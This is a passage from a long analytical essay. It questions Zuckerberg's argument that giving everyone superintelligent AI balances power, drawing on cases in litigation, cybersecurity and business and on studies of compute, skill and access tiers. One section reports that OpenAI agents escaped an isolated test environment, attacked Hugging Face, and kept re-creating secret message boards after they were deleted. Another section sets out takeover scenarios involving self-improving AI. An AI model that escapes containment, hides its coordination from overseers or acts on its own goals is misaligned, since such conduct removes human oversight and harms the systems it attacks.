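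Wingate, Burns and Barney give the example of startups that sell cheap AI therapists. Since they all build on similar models, their products will perform about the same. One might do better at first because it has tested its system more carefully, but others can copy that. Wingate, Burns and Barney expect the long-run winner to have something harder to copy, such as partnerships that bring in patients or a network of customers who recommend it to their friends. McKinsey Quarterly found a similar pattern in banking. Customers took up mobile apps widely between 2018 and 2022, but the leading banks extended their lead by rebuilding the whole process of serving a customer around digital tools and AI, rather than through the apps.

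Which complements stay scarce depends on what AI cannot do. Wingate and his co-authors expect human creativity to stay scarce, because they think AI recombines what it has seen but is poor at going beyond it. That argument is weaker now that Alpöge and Claude have produced their computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Agents still do badly at open-ended research, so human judgement remains somewhat scarce for now. If they become good at it, creativity will stop being scarce, as arithmetic did, and firms will have to rely on things that thinking alone cannot quickly produce, such as land, licences, chips and a reputation for honesty.

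The company that gives the intelligence away may also own a complement to it. Toph's Notes, a reader's excerpts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper on openness in AI, describe a software firm that gives away its program because users will then pay for its advice and support. A developer with its own data centres, advertising business or billions of users could have a similar reason to give everyone a model.

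### From OpenAI's founding to Zuckerberg's essay

The balance-of-power version of the argument was part of OpenAI's founding purpose. OpenAI's December 2015 announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". In an interview about the launch, the journalist Steven Levy asked Musk and Altman whether this would also empower someone like Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and can together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI, vastly more powerful than anything else, going wrong or falling into the wrong hands with nothing able to counteract it.

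Within a week, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* in reply. He imagined people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts and send the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but within a week somebody builds a bomb slightly wrong, and the mistake destroys half the world.

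Alexander thought Dr. Evil was less of a danger than a Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first and does not worry about safety. A careful Dr. Good might discover how to build a powerful AI and hold off until he had tested it. If he published his findings, Dr. Amoral could download them and go ahead at once, so the most careless person in the world would determine how soon the AI was built. Alexander agreed that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because many people would then have AIs of about equal ability. If AI improved suddenly, he thought sharing would not help, because an AI beyond anyone's control would follow too soon after the first useful one.

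Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the first human-level AI would need a lot of computing power, and campaigned against large, secret AI projects. The cost of that computing power rules out most Dr. Amorals, but not the rich ones. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever worried about this in an email from early 2016, quoted in Willison (2024). He wrote that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, and that everyone should benefit from the results even if the company did not share the science.

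Alexander's example of a sudden takeoff was an AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by February 1. Claude proved it in November 2026, with a mathematician's guidance, but after years of more gradual progress at several companies. So far, progress has been closer to the conditions in which Alexander thought sharing could work.

Zuckerberg took up the idea in a July 2025 memo, though SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Meta would keep superintelligence proprietary. A year later he returned to it in a Wall Street Journal article and then in a much longer essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He uses "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses human ability, and argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone because people want incompatible things. He thinks safety should come from a balance of power, in which billions of people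 have their own agents and keep one another in check. He told Axios that he worried more about centralization than about any of the specific risks others were discussing.

To support this, he asks readers to imagine that one person has a superintelligent lawyer, cybersecurity system or business, and then that everyone has one. In each case he expects the monopoly to turn out badly and sharing to turn out well, but the cases are less alike than he suggests.

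### A superintelligent lawyer for everyone

The argument works best for litigation. Suppose the side with the better case has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance of winning, when the lawyers are equally good, and a superintelligent lawyer multiplies a client's odds by 5. If only the side with the worse case has such a lawyer, the odds become 4 to 5, and the better case wins only 44 percent of the time. If both sides have one, the advantages cancel and the better case wins 80 percent of the time again. Shared access would therefore make litigation fairer, since many people now go to court against much better lawyers or with no lawyer at all.

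Attack and defence are also fairly symmetrical in court. Both sides argue about the same evidence before the same judge, who must hear both, and an appeal can sometimes undo a wrong decision. A dishonest litigant who wins a case seriously harms the opponent but seldom the whole society.

But the tools cancel out only if they are equally strong, and having the same model may not be enough. Meta plans to offer a free version and auction extra compute. Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg writes that the police and the military will be able to use their larger supply of compute to get "significantly more intelligence from the same models". A large company could do the same in a lawsuit against a customer who uses the free version. If the extra compute doubled the company's odds, a customer with the better case would win 67 percent of the time instead of 80.

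Courts would also have to change. When arguments cost almost nothing to produce, both sides can submit thousands of pages, and the judge still has to decide. With equally good lawyers, neither side would have an advantage, but cases would wait much longer for a decision unless judges also had AI that both sides trusted.

### Cybersecurity for everyone

Zuckerberg argues that one person with a superintelligent hacking system could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had one, all systems would become more secure because defenders would find and fix the weaknesses first. Having the same tools does not by itself make the two sides evenly matched, because a defender has to protect every way into a system while an attacker needs only one.

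Suppose an organisation has 1,000 possible weak points, and attackers have a 0.1 percent chance of getting through each one in a year. The chance that they get through at least one is 63 percent. If AI makes each point ten times as hard to break through, that falls to about 10 percent. But if attackers use the same AI to make ten times as many attempts, it rises back to about 63 percent. Sharing the tool makes the organisation safer only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

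Defenders also have some advantages. They can inspect their code before they release it, and one repair can protect every user who installs it. Software has a limited number of flaws, so defenders might eventually find nearly all of them. Zuckerberg expects security to be "definitively" better once superintelligence has made most of the world's code verifiably secure. That could well be true in the long run, but in the meantime an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may take months to update its computers.

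The essay also makes an argument for safety that does not depend on equal access. Zuckerberg writes that defenders must always have more power and resources than attackers, and that in some cases they will have more advanced models too. He wants laboratories to give the government new models before training has finished, so that it can secure critical systems. These proposals are sensible, but they would protect people by giving defenders an advantage in intelligence, so they would achieve nothing if shared access removed that advantage.

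The harm from one successful attack depends on the target. A company with good backups can recover from an attack that destroys its files, but nobody can take back stolen medical records. A deliberately released disease could be far worse. Suppose that 3 billion people have an AI that could help with such an attack, that one in ten million of them wants to carry one out, and that each of these has a 1 percent chance of success. There would then be 300 would-be attackers and a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If half of them changed their minds, the chance would still be 78 percent. Altman's point that most people are good holds in this example, where all but 300 of the 3 billion mean no harm, but at least one attack would still probably succeed. To prevent a disaster, good people's AIs would have to stop almost every attempt or contain the disease very quickly.

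Zuckerberg answers that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would control the physical materials, speed up the development and approval of treatments, and change course if harmful cases began to appear. Controls on materials could lower the 1 percent considerably. But waiting for harmful cases is reasonable only if the early ones do little damage. Casey Newton objects in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that the essay never explains how to handle a harm that society cannot learn from by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. Nielsen (2024) sees the underlying difficulty throughout science, because understanding the world better gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it. Limiting access to AI would not remove that difficulty either, but it would reduce the number of people who could attempt to cause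 such harm.

### Superintelligence for every business

Zuckerberg writes that a business with the only superintelligence would outcompete all the others, whereas an economy in which everyone had it would be more dynamic and more widely prosperous. The first claim is hard to dispute, and the second is partly right because competition between firms is quite different from attack and defence. When two firms use the same AI to make better products, they may gain no advantage over each other, but their customers benefit. Losing to a better product is also usually less harmful to a firm, and easier to recover from, than a cyberattack is to its victim.

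Even if every firm had the same AI, large firms would still have more customers, data and money, and better-known names, and AI could make all of these more valuable. But large firms have also relied on being able to hire thousands of skilled people, and that advantage shrinks if three people with AI agents can do the same work. Zuckerberg predicts more companies with fewer employees each. Which effect is larger probably depends on the industry. In markets such as social media, where customers want to be where everyone else is, a single success may keep one firm ahead for many years, even if its rivals have equally good AI.

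Even if users have equal access to an AI, the company that supplies it is in a different position. Shimabukuro (2026) reports an objection from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades arguing for decentralised AI, that power can be balanced among a system's users while control of the system is not. If everyone's agent runs on Meta's computers and under Meta's terms, Goertzel writes, "This is home ownership in a company town." The users may be equal to one another, but they all depend on Meta. Writing for the Lowy Institute, Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt likewise point out that Meta could make individuals more capable and itself more powerful at the same time.

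Open-weight models are a partial answer, since Meta could not take back copies that people had already downloaded, but running them still requires chips. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, argues that the companies that own most of the world's computing power would decide who gets to use it, even if the models are freely available. She suggests requiring these companies to serve all customers on equal terms, as telephone networks must, and reserving a share of each new data centre's capacity for schools, charities and local governments.

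### AI that no user controls

In all three thought experiments, the AI does what its user wants. Alexander's main complaint in 2015 was that OpenAI's founders had assumed this too. He joked that if Dr. Evil ever managed to use a superintelligence, people should "cry tears of joy", because somebody would have worked out how to control one. A balance of power between users does not protect them against an AI that acts on goals none of them gave it.

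By August 2026 this concern was no longer only theoretical. Zuckerberg mentions that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used widely available open models to repair its systems after a security incident, which shows that open models can help defenders. But the attackers were OpenAI's own AI agents, acting without instructions from any malicious person. They had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to Platformer, they coordinated on secret message boards and set the boards up again after OpenAI deleted them.

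To address this problem, Zuckerberg wants many agents with different goals to check one another, and he thinks it would help if they came from several laboratories whose models had different values. That is a reasonable safeguard, but it fits badly with the first premise. The more alike everyone's AI is, the less advantage anyone has, but the more likely all the agents are to fail in the same way at the same time, so they are less able to act as independent checks.

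He also argues that if billions of people use personal agents and examine what they do, we will have solved the problem of making AI serve people's interests, because nobody would adopt an agent they did not trust. Wide adoption would be evidence that agents behave well in everyday use, but much weaker evidence of how they behave when nobody can check. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* made a related objection to the 2025 memo, pointing out that superintelligence usually means software that surpasses people in every domain. Users would then be judging the work of something that understood their affairs better than they did.

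He raises the hardest case for his theory himself. In Meta's essay, he writes that an AI that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electrical power, and could then outweigh everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's compute. With that gain, an AI with 1 percent of the compute would have 100 units of effective computing power against 99 for the rest of the world. With 5 percent, it would have 500 against 95.

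Zuckerberg proposes that laboratories devote a large majority of their compute to people's own goals and only a minority to self-improvement. By the same arithmetic, even if people kept 95 percent of the compute, they would have less than a fifth as much effective computing power as the self-improving system, unless they also got its discoveries. If they got those discoveries immediately, they would be ahead by 95 to 5. The balance would depend on how quickly a laboratory shared what its AI had learned, and on whether it could still control the AI well enough to share anything. Zuckerberg also suggests that several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time, but he admits that there may be no reason to expect the resulting AIs to be benevolent.

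### Better off without getting ahead

If both premises hold and people stay in control of their AI, equal access would still bring large benefits. Suppose 100 students apply for ten places at a medical school and each gets an excellent AI tutor. Ten will still get in, so the average applicant's chance of admission won't change. But all 100 will know more biology, the ten who get in will probably become better doctors, and their patients will benefit without having competed with anyone.

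The same is true of firms. If AI halves the cost of preparing a tax return for every accountant in a city, no accountant gains on the others, and because they compete, they pass most of the saving on to their clients. People would gain much less from equal access when they want something only a few can have, such as a house on a particular street or the top place in a contest. They might all spend more on AI and end up in the same order as before.

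In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg relies mainly on these shared gains when he writes about tutors, new medicines and small businesses. But he calls a lead of even two months in the race between AI developers "incredibly valuable" and supports export controls to slow foreign laboratories. Both views can be right, because a patient with a new medicine loses nothing when other patients get it too, while a laboratory that shares its best model gives up its lead.

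## Why users of the same model get different results

A laboratory's customers can get answers of different quality from the same model, because quality also depends on how much compute each customer pays for, how well they set the task, and whether they can tell a good answer from a bad one. These differences contradict the assumption behind the argument from shared access, which is that the same model gives each user the same intelligence.

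### What extra compute buys

The simplest way to spend more on an answer is to let the model reason for longer, so that it can check its steps or try another approach. Many developers let customers set a model's level of effort. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives an OpenAI model's scores at five of these levels on an index that covers knowledge work, coding and science. A newer version has since replaced that model.

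| Effort | Score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

Artificial Analysis puts the average cost of a task with GPT-6 Astra at $1.42 at low effort and $6.24 at max. At low effort, the model scores about the same as the median model in its price range, and at max it is among the best available. Going from low to medium effort adds nine points to its score and takes less than twice as many tokens, while going from medium to max adds five points and takes three times as many.

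A user can also run the model many times and keep the best answer, which works well if there is a way to identify it. METR (2026) cites AlphaCode, an early programming system whose programs could be checked with tests. It solved almost no problems on the first try, over 15 percent with 1,000 tries and over 30 percent with a million. Without an automatic check, users have to take a majority vote or use another model to select an answer, and METR cites evidence that the results of these methods stop improving after several hundred tries.

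Paying for a team of agents is a less reliable way to get better answers. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts, and gave both the same number of reasoning tokens. The single agent did as well or better unless it had trouble using all the information it was given. Much of the advantage that earlier studies reported for teams probably came from the teams' extra compute. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) describes a "coordination tax", which is the information agents lose when they compress what they know into messages to each other. For agents that serve customers, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) argues that anyone who wants to use a team should have to show that it's better.

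The best way to divide a budget also depends on the model. *Infrathon* (2026) had agents speed up the software that runs AI systems, and compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs that used the same total chip time. OpenAI's Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Anthropic's Claude did better with the long run on three and with the shorter runs on the other three. Two users with the same model and budget could get different results if only one of them knows how to divide it.

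### Where the returns fall off

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how far scores keep rising when models get much more inference compute than usual. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports large gains on some tests and almost none on others.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
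| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Pro) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics result is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. In software, the usual budget was already large, so the small gain does not mean that compute is useless there. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25 percent. In medicine, by contrast, more than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference.

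According to AISI, extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. Telling the agent whether it is right has a similar effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised scores by 25.2 points when models were told after each attempt whether it was correct, and by 9.3 points when they were not. A user who can recognise a correct answer therefore gets much more out of the same amount of compute.

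In AISI's tests, spending had the largest effect on cybersecurity tasks. With a budget of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, the best models could complete tasks about 14 hours long 80 percent of the time, up from about 2 hours. Newer models also gained more from extra compute than older ones did. If that continues, the gap between rich and poor users of the same model will grow as models improve, at least on tasks like these.

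On other tasks, spending more stops improving results quite quickly. In *FutureSim* (2026), GPT-5.5 forecast world events more accurately as it reasoned for longer, but its highest reasoning setting was no better than the one below. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) argues that this is typical, in that an agent can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. METR (2026) found a similar limit when it used agents to speed up the training of a small language model that people had already improved many times. Human experts needed very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent improvement. The agents matched or beat that return only up to a budget of between zero and $3,000, depending on the model.

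A project can still keep improving slowly for a long time. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a month of AI research on predicting cell behaviour that cost $7,703. The first $1,220 bought 56 percent of the total gain, and after that, the same amount of improvement cost six times as much. The campaign had reached no clear ceiling when it ended. A competitor who stopped at $1,220 would have gained more per dollar but finished with a worse result.

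Good technique can improve results more than a larger budget. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two ways of connecting the model to a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the model could carry forward only the notes it saved, it scored 17.5 percent at low effort and 62.7 percent at max effort. When the software also preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored 98.0 and 98.6 percent. The low-effort run with preserved reasoning cost about $21,300, while the max-effort run with only notes cost about $26,100. Once someone publishes a technique like this, other users can copy it, but a poorer user can't match a larger budget.

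### Two litigants

Suppose two people sue each other, and both use the same AI lawyer. One can spend $100 on compute and the other $10,000. A thorough search for a precedent that would decide the case costs $10, so the first can afford 10 searches and the second 1,000. The value of the extra searches depends on how hard the precedent is to find.

| Chance that one search finds it | With $100 | With $10,000 |
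|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 65% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a routine case, the larger budget helps little because both sides find what they need. It also doesn't help if the precedent does not exist. The budget matters most when the answer is obscure but an AI can find it with enough searching. The calculation assumes that each search is independent, which overstates the richer side's advantage, since the same model tends to miss the same things.

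A precedent is also fairly easy to recognise, because the AI can look it up and read it. It is much harder to tell which of 1,000 opening statements will persuade a judge. If the AI lawyer cannot tell, the richer litigant gains nothing by having it write 1,000 instead of ten.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the technical governance team at MIRI, an AI safety institute, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 times as much inference compute to perform equally well. At that rate, a user with 100 times the inference budget of another gets about the same benefit as from a model trained with 27 times the compute. This holds only until the returns to inference level off, which MIRI found they do for models from every period it studied.

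Finding the precedent is useful only if it changes who wins. Suppose two sides have equally good cases, and each tenfold increase in spending multiplies a side's odds of winning by 1.5. A litigant with $10,000 then wins 69 percent of the time against one with $100. If compute becomes ten times cheaper, both can buy ten times as much, so the odds stay the same. But if compute beyond what $1,000 originally bought doesn't help, the richer litigant wins 60 percent of the time before the price drop and 50 percent after it.

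Whether a faster-growing budget gives a lasting advantage in performance depends on whether the measure of performance has an upper limit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any measure with a limit, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly, the performance gap between a fast-growing budget and a slow-growing one eventually shrinks to nothing. On a measure without a limit, the gap can last forever. The same ability can often be measured both ways. An AI that gets each step right 99 percent of the time seems hardly worse than one that does so 99.9 percent of the time, but on a task with 100 steps, the first succeeds 37 percent of the time and the second 90 percent.

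Fogelson and colleagues treat contests as a separate case, because a reward may go to whoever ranks first. If a government gives a contract to the highest-scoring bidder, a bidder can win all of it by a thousandth of a point. A small lead matters less in a trial, because judges are somewhat unpredictable and the side with the stronger legal case often wins anyway.

Outspending the other side also makes sense only when enough money is at stake. In the example where the richer side wins 69 percent of the time, the extra $9,900 raises its chance of winning by 19 points, so the spending pays for itself only if the dispute is worth more than about $51,000. In an argument over a $2,000 deposit, neither side has a good reason to spend much more than the other. Equal access to a good model would probably make small disputes fairer but change large ones less.

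Meta plans to auction extra compute, which it says will direct capacity to whatever people "collectively find most valuable". An auction measures value by what people will pay, which depends on how much money they have. A company willing to pay $10,000 to defeat a customer's claim can outbid a customer who badly needs the money from that claim but has only $100.

### When AI narrows the gap between people

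Budgets matter less in most office work, where an employer pays for everyone on a team to use the same AI. Differences in results then come from the users themselves, and in many experiments AI reduces those differences.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant to different staff at different times. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents became faster and better, and the 2023 version of the paper reported a 34 percent improvement for novices. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The study suggests that the assistant had learned the best agents' habits and passed them on to the other agents, so the best agents had little to learn from it.

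Employees of one company have passed through the same hiring process, so they resemble one another more than people in general do. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by recruiting 1,174 adults in Argentina with different levels of education for *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* Each participant had to use several documents to work out what had gone wrong in a business, then answer an email from an imaginary boss with a diagnosis and a proposed solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

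Without AI, the more educated group did better by 0.55 standard deviations. AI reduced this gap by about three quarters, to 0.14. Both groups improved a great deal. The remaining difference seems to come partly from how people used the assistant, since the more educated participants wrote more detailed requests and organised the work better.

Everyone then answered further questions about the same problem without AI. The less educated participants who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who had not, so they had learned something. But they were again 0.20 standard deviations behind the more educated users, even though the two groups' work had been similar when both had the AI.

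Most of the earlier trials that Cruces and colleagues review had similar results. On tasks that suited the model, AI improved the work of the weaker half of 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants by about 43 percent and that of the stronger half by 17 percent. In three experiments with 4,867 software developers, an AI assistant increased completed tasks by 26 percent, and less experienced developers gained more.

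### When AI widens it

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen entrepreneurs from a group of 640 in Kenya received an AI business adviser. On average, the adviser had no clear effect on revenues or profits. But businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with it, and those that had been doing well may have done over 15 percent better. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed.

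Suppose an adviser gives every business owner the same ten ideas, of which five would raise profits by 5 percent and five would lower them by 5 percent. An owner who chooses good ideas 80 percent of the time gains an average of 3 percent per idea chosen. An owner who chooses them only 30 percent of the time loses an average of 2 percent per idea and would have been better off without the adviser.

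Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found a similar split among people who used a language model to teach themselves a technical subject. Their skill at getting useful answers from the model and checking them predicted who would gain, while their grades and prior knowledge did not. The most skilled gained a great deal, and the least skilled gained little or did worse than they would have with ordinary materials. Giving people a map of the subject's main concepts narrowed the gap, so at least part of it is easy to fix.

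The evidence on programmers is mixed. In contrast to the three experiments, Daniotti and colleagues found in data on more than 160,000 developers that the gains went mainly to experienced ones. The experiments are better evidence of what happens when a company hands out an assistant, but the larger data set may be more informative about what happens when developers decide for themselves how to use one.

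The kind of task explains much of the difference between the studies. A support agent gets a suggested reply that is usually good enough to send, and in Argentina the AI could write most of the email, so a weak user could get a good result by accepting what the AI wrote. A shop owner in Kenya who gets business advice from AI has to decide which suggestion fits the shop, carry it out, and perhaps wait months to learn whether it was a mistake. Judgement matters more in this kind of task, and AI gives people with poor judgement more chances to go wrong.

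An AI that acts instead of advising should make the user's skill less important, at least when the goal is clear. In Argentina, participants who relied heavily on the assistant did well even if they put little effort into the task. An agent that could run an online shop might likewise get good results for an owner with poor judgement, as long as its own judgement was better. But as results depend less on the user, they depend more on how much the agent can spend, so differences in budget might partly replace differences in skill as a source of inequality. None of these experiments tested this, because they all gave people assistants or advisers.

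### Data, chips, customers and trust

Users with equal skill and equal inference budgets may still have different information to give the model. The customer-support company had records of how its best agents solved problems, and an AI trained on them could teach those methods to new staff. A rival with the same underlying model but no such records would have had a less useful assistant. The study did not compare the company with its rivals, so it shows that private data can be valuable, but not that the data gave the company a lead. *Context Scaling* (2026) also points out that filling a model's input with a million tokens of static documents may add little, and recommends spending on the particular information a decision needs.

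Capital matters when an AI has to test its ideas. In METR's experiment with the small language model, running the tests was 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most attempts, partly because the agents used their chips wastefully. In the month of research on cells, chips were 52 percent of the cost. A user who could afford only the AI's reasoning could not have found out which of its ideas worked.

A company with wider distribution can keep its users even when a competitor offers a better model. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing, before Google had released anything comparable. By the end of the year, Bing's share of searches worldwide had risen by less than one percentage point, to under 4 percent, according to the web-traffic firm StatCounter. Google was already the default search engine on most phones and browsers, and few people changed that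 setting.

Users of the same model can get different results because people trust some of them more than others. In a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde showed more than 2,000 people answers to medical questions. Some believed that the answers came from a doctor, and others that an AI had written them or helped to. Those who thought AI was involved found the same answers less reliable and were less willing to follow them. A doctor whom patients already trust could therefore get more out of a model's advice than a new company selling the same advice under its own name. This advantage may fade as people get used to AI.

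### Similar answers for everyone

Users of the same model also tend to produce similar work, which makes it harder for any of them to stand out. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested this in 2024 by having about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better, and the least creative writers improved most. But the AI-assisted stories were also more alike than the ones people wrote alone.

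Similar outputs do no harm when a task has a correct answer, such as preparing a tax return. They matter more when people compete to be different. If the owners of 100 new restaurants ask the same model for a name and it gives 20 of them the same one, those 20 restaurants will open under the same name. An owner who describes the street, the cook and the menu in detail will probably get a more distinctive name.

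## Who has access to the strongest models

By late 2026, the strongest models were not on sale, and developers offered the rest on very different terms. The argument from shared access assumes instead that competitors have the same chance to use every model that matters, as restaurant owners do when they ask a public model for a name.

### Four tiers of access

| Tier | Example | Who can use it |
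|---|---|---|
| Internal | the research version of Claude behind the Riemann proof | the developer's staff |
| Selected users | Claude Mythos 5 | customers the developer has chosen |
| Public and paid | Claude Fable 5.2 | anyone who pays and follows the developer's rules |
| Open-weight | Kimi K3.1 Pro | anyone with enough hardware |

Outsiders know little about the strongest models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, but some of the evidence is public. Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also ran on unreleased models.

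Selected users sometimes get the same model as the public, but with fewer restrictions. According to a forum post, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model, and Fable 5 is the public version, with strict guardrails on biology and hacking. These guardrails probably don't matter to an accountant, but they may greatly limit a security team that wants to attack its own software to find flaws.

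Anyone can download an open-weight model, but few people can run the largest ones. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the Chinese model has 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, nearly 50 times what a computer with 32 gigabytes has. Most users will therefore pay a company to run it. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, lists Moonshot's own price as $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Open weights benefit these users mainly because they can choose between suppliers and Moonshot cannot take the model away from every supplier.

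### How far behind the open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag between the bottom two tiers in days. He takes an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and finds when a publicly sold closed model first scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. Kimi was still the best open model on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with a score of 368.

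The lag is therefore smallest on release day. If a new open model arrived every 90 days, each 64 days behind on arrival, open models would be 109 days behind on average. Extrapolating the trend is also risky. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended past lags on a similar index to predict the date when open models would catch up, but Raschka found them 93 days behind on that date.

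On its own capabilities index, Epoch AI put open models an average of three months and 7 points behind the strongest models in October 2025, and four months and 8 points behind in May 2026. If doubling the training compute adds about 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a developer would need about 3.4 times as much compute to make up 8 points without better algorithms.

The lag of any single model is much less certain than these averages. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, at 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. The bottom of that range is below the score of GPT-5, which was more than eight months old by then, and the top is level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6.

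Open models' lag also depends on what a test measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for hacking and for using photographs to work out how to assemble furniture. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

| Measure | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| Progress Index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
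| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Developers can train a model on public test questions deliberately, or by accident because copies are all over the web. Open models lag behind closed ones by longer on private tests, which suggests that this training has raised open models' public scores more. The lag on private tests is therefore probably closer to what a user with a new problem would notice.

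The estimates also differ on whether open models are catching up. On those 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1. But Raschka finds that R1 was 130 days behind on release, about twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Lagging behind the best models matters less when a task has a fixed difficulty, because a model that can do the task can still do it after better ones appear. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn newly published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. GLM-5.3 could do this despite being six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

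### Falling prices

Older capabilities also spread because they quickly become cheap. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and about $6 in two.

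That may be too fast for many kinds of work. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year. At the lower rate, the same work would still cost $40 after two years. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr points out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so prices may have fallen faster than costs. Prices per benchmark question also leave out the retries and human checking that open-ended work needs.

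The price of a given level of capability falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66 percent a quarter, and half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for being first, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Buyers who need the best model today have to pay the developer's price, while those who can wait a year get the same capability for a small fraction of it.

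Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. A small closed model may be the best offer for a customer who wants last year's quality at a low price.

### Open releases and copying

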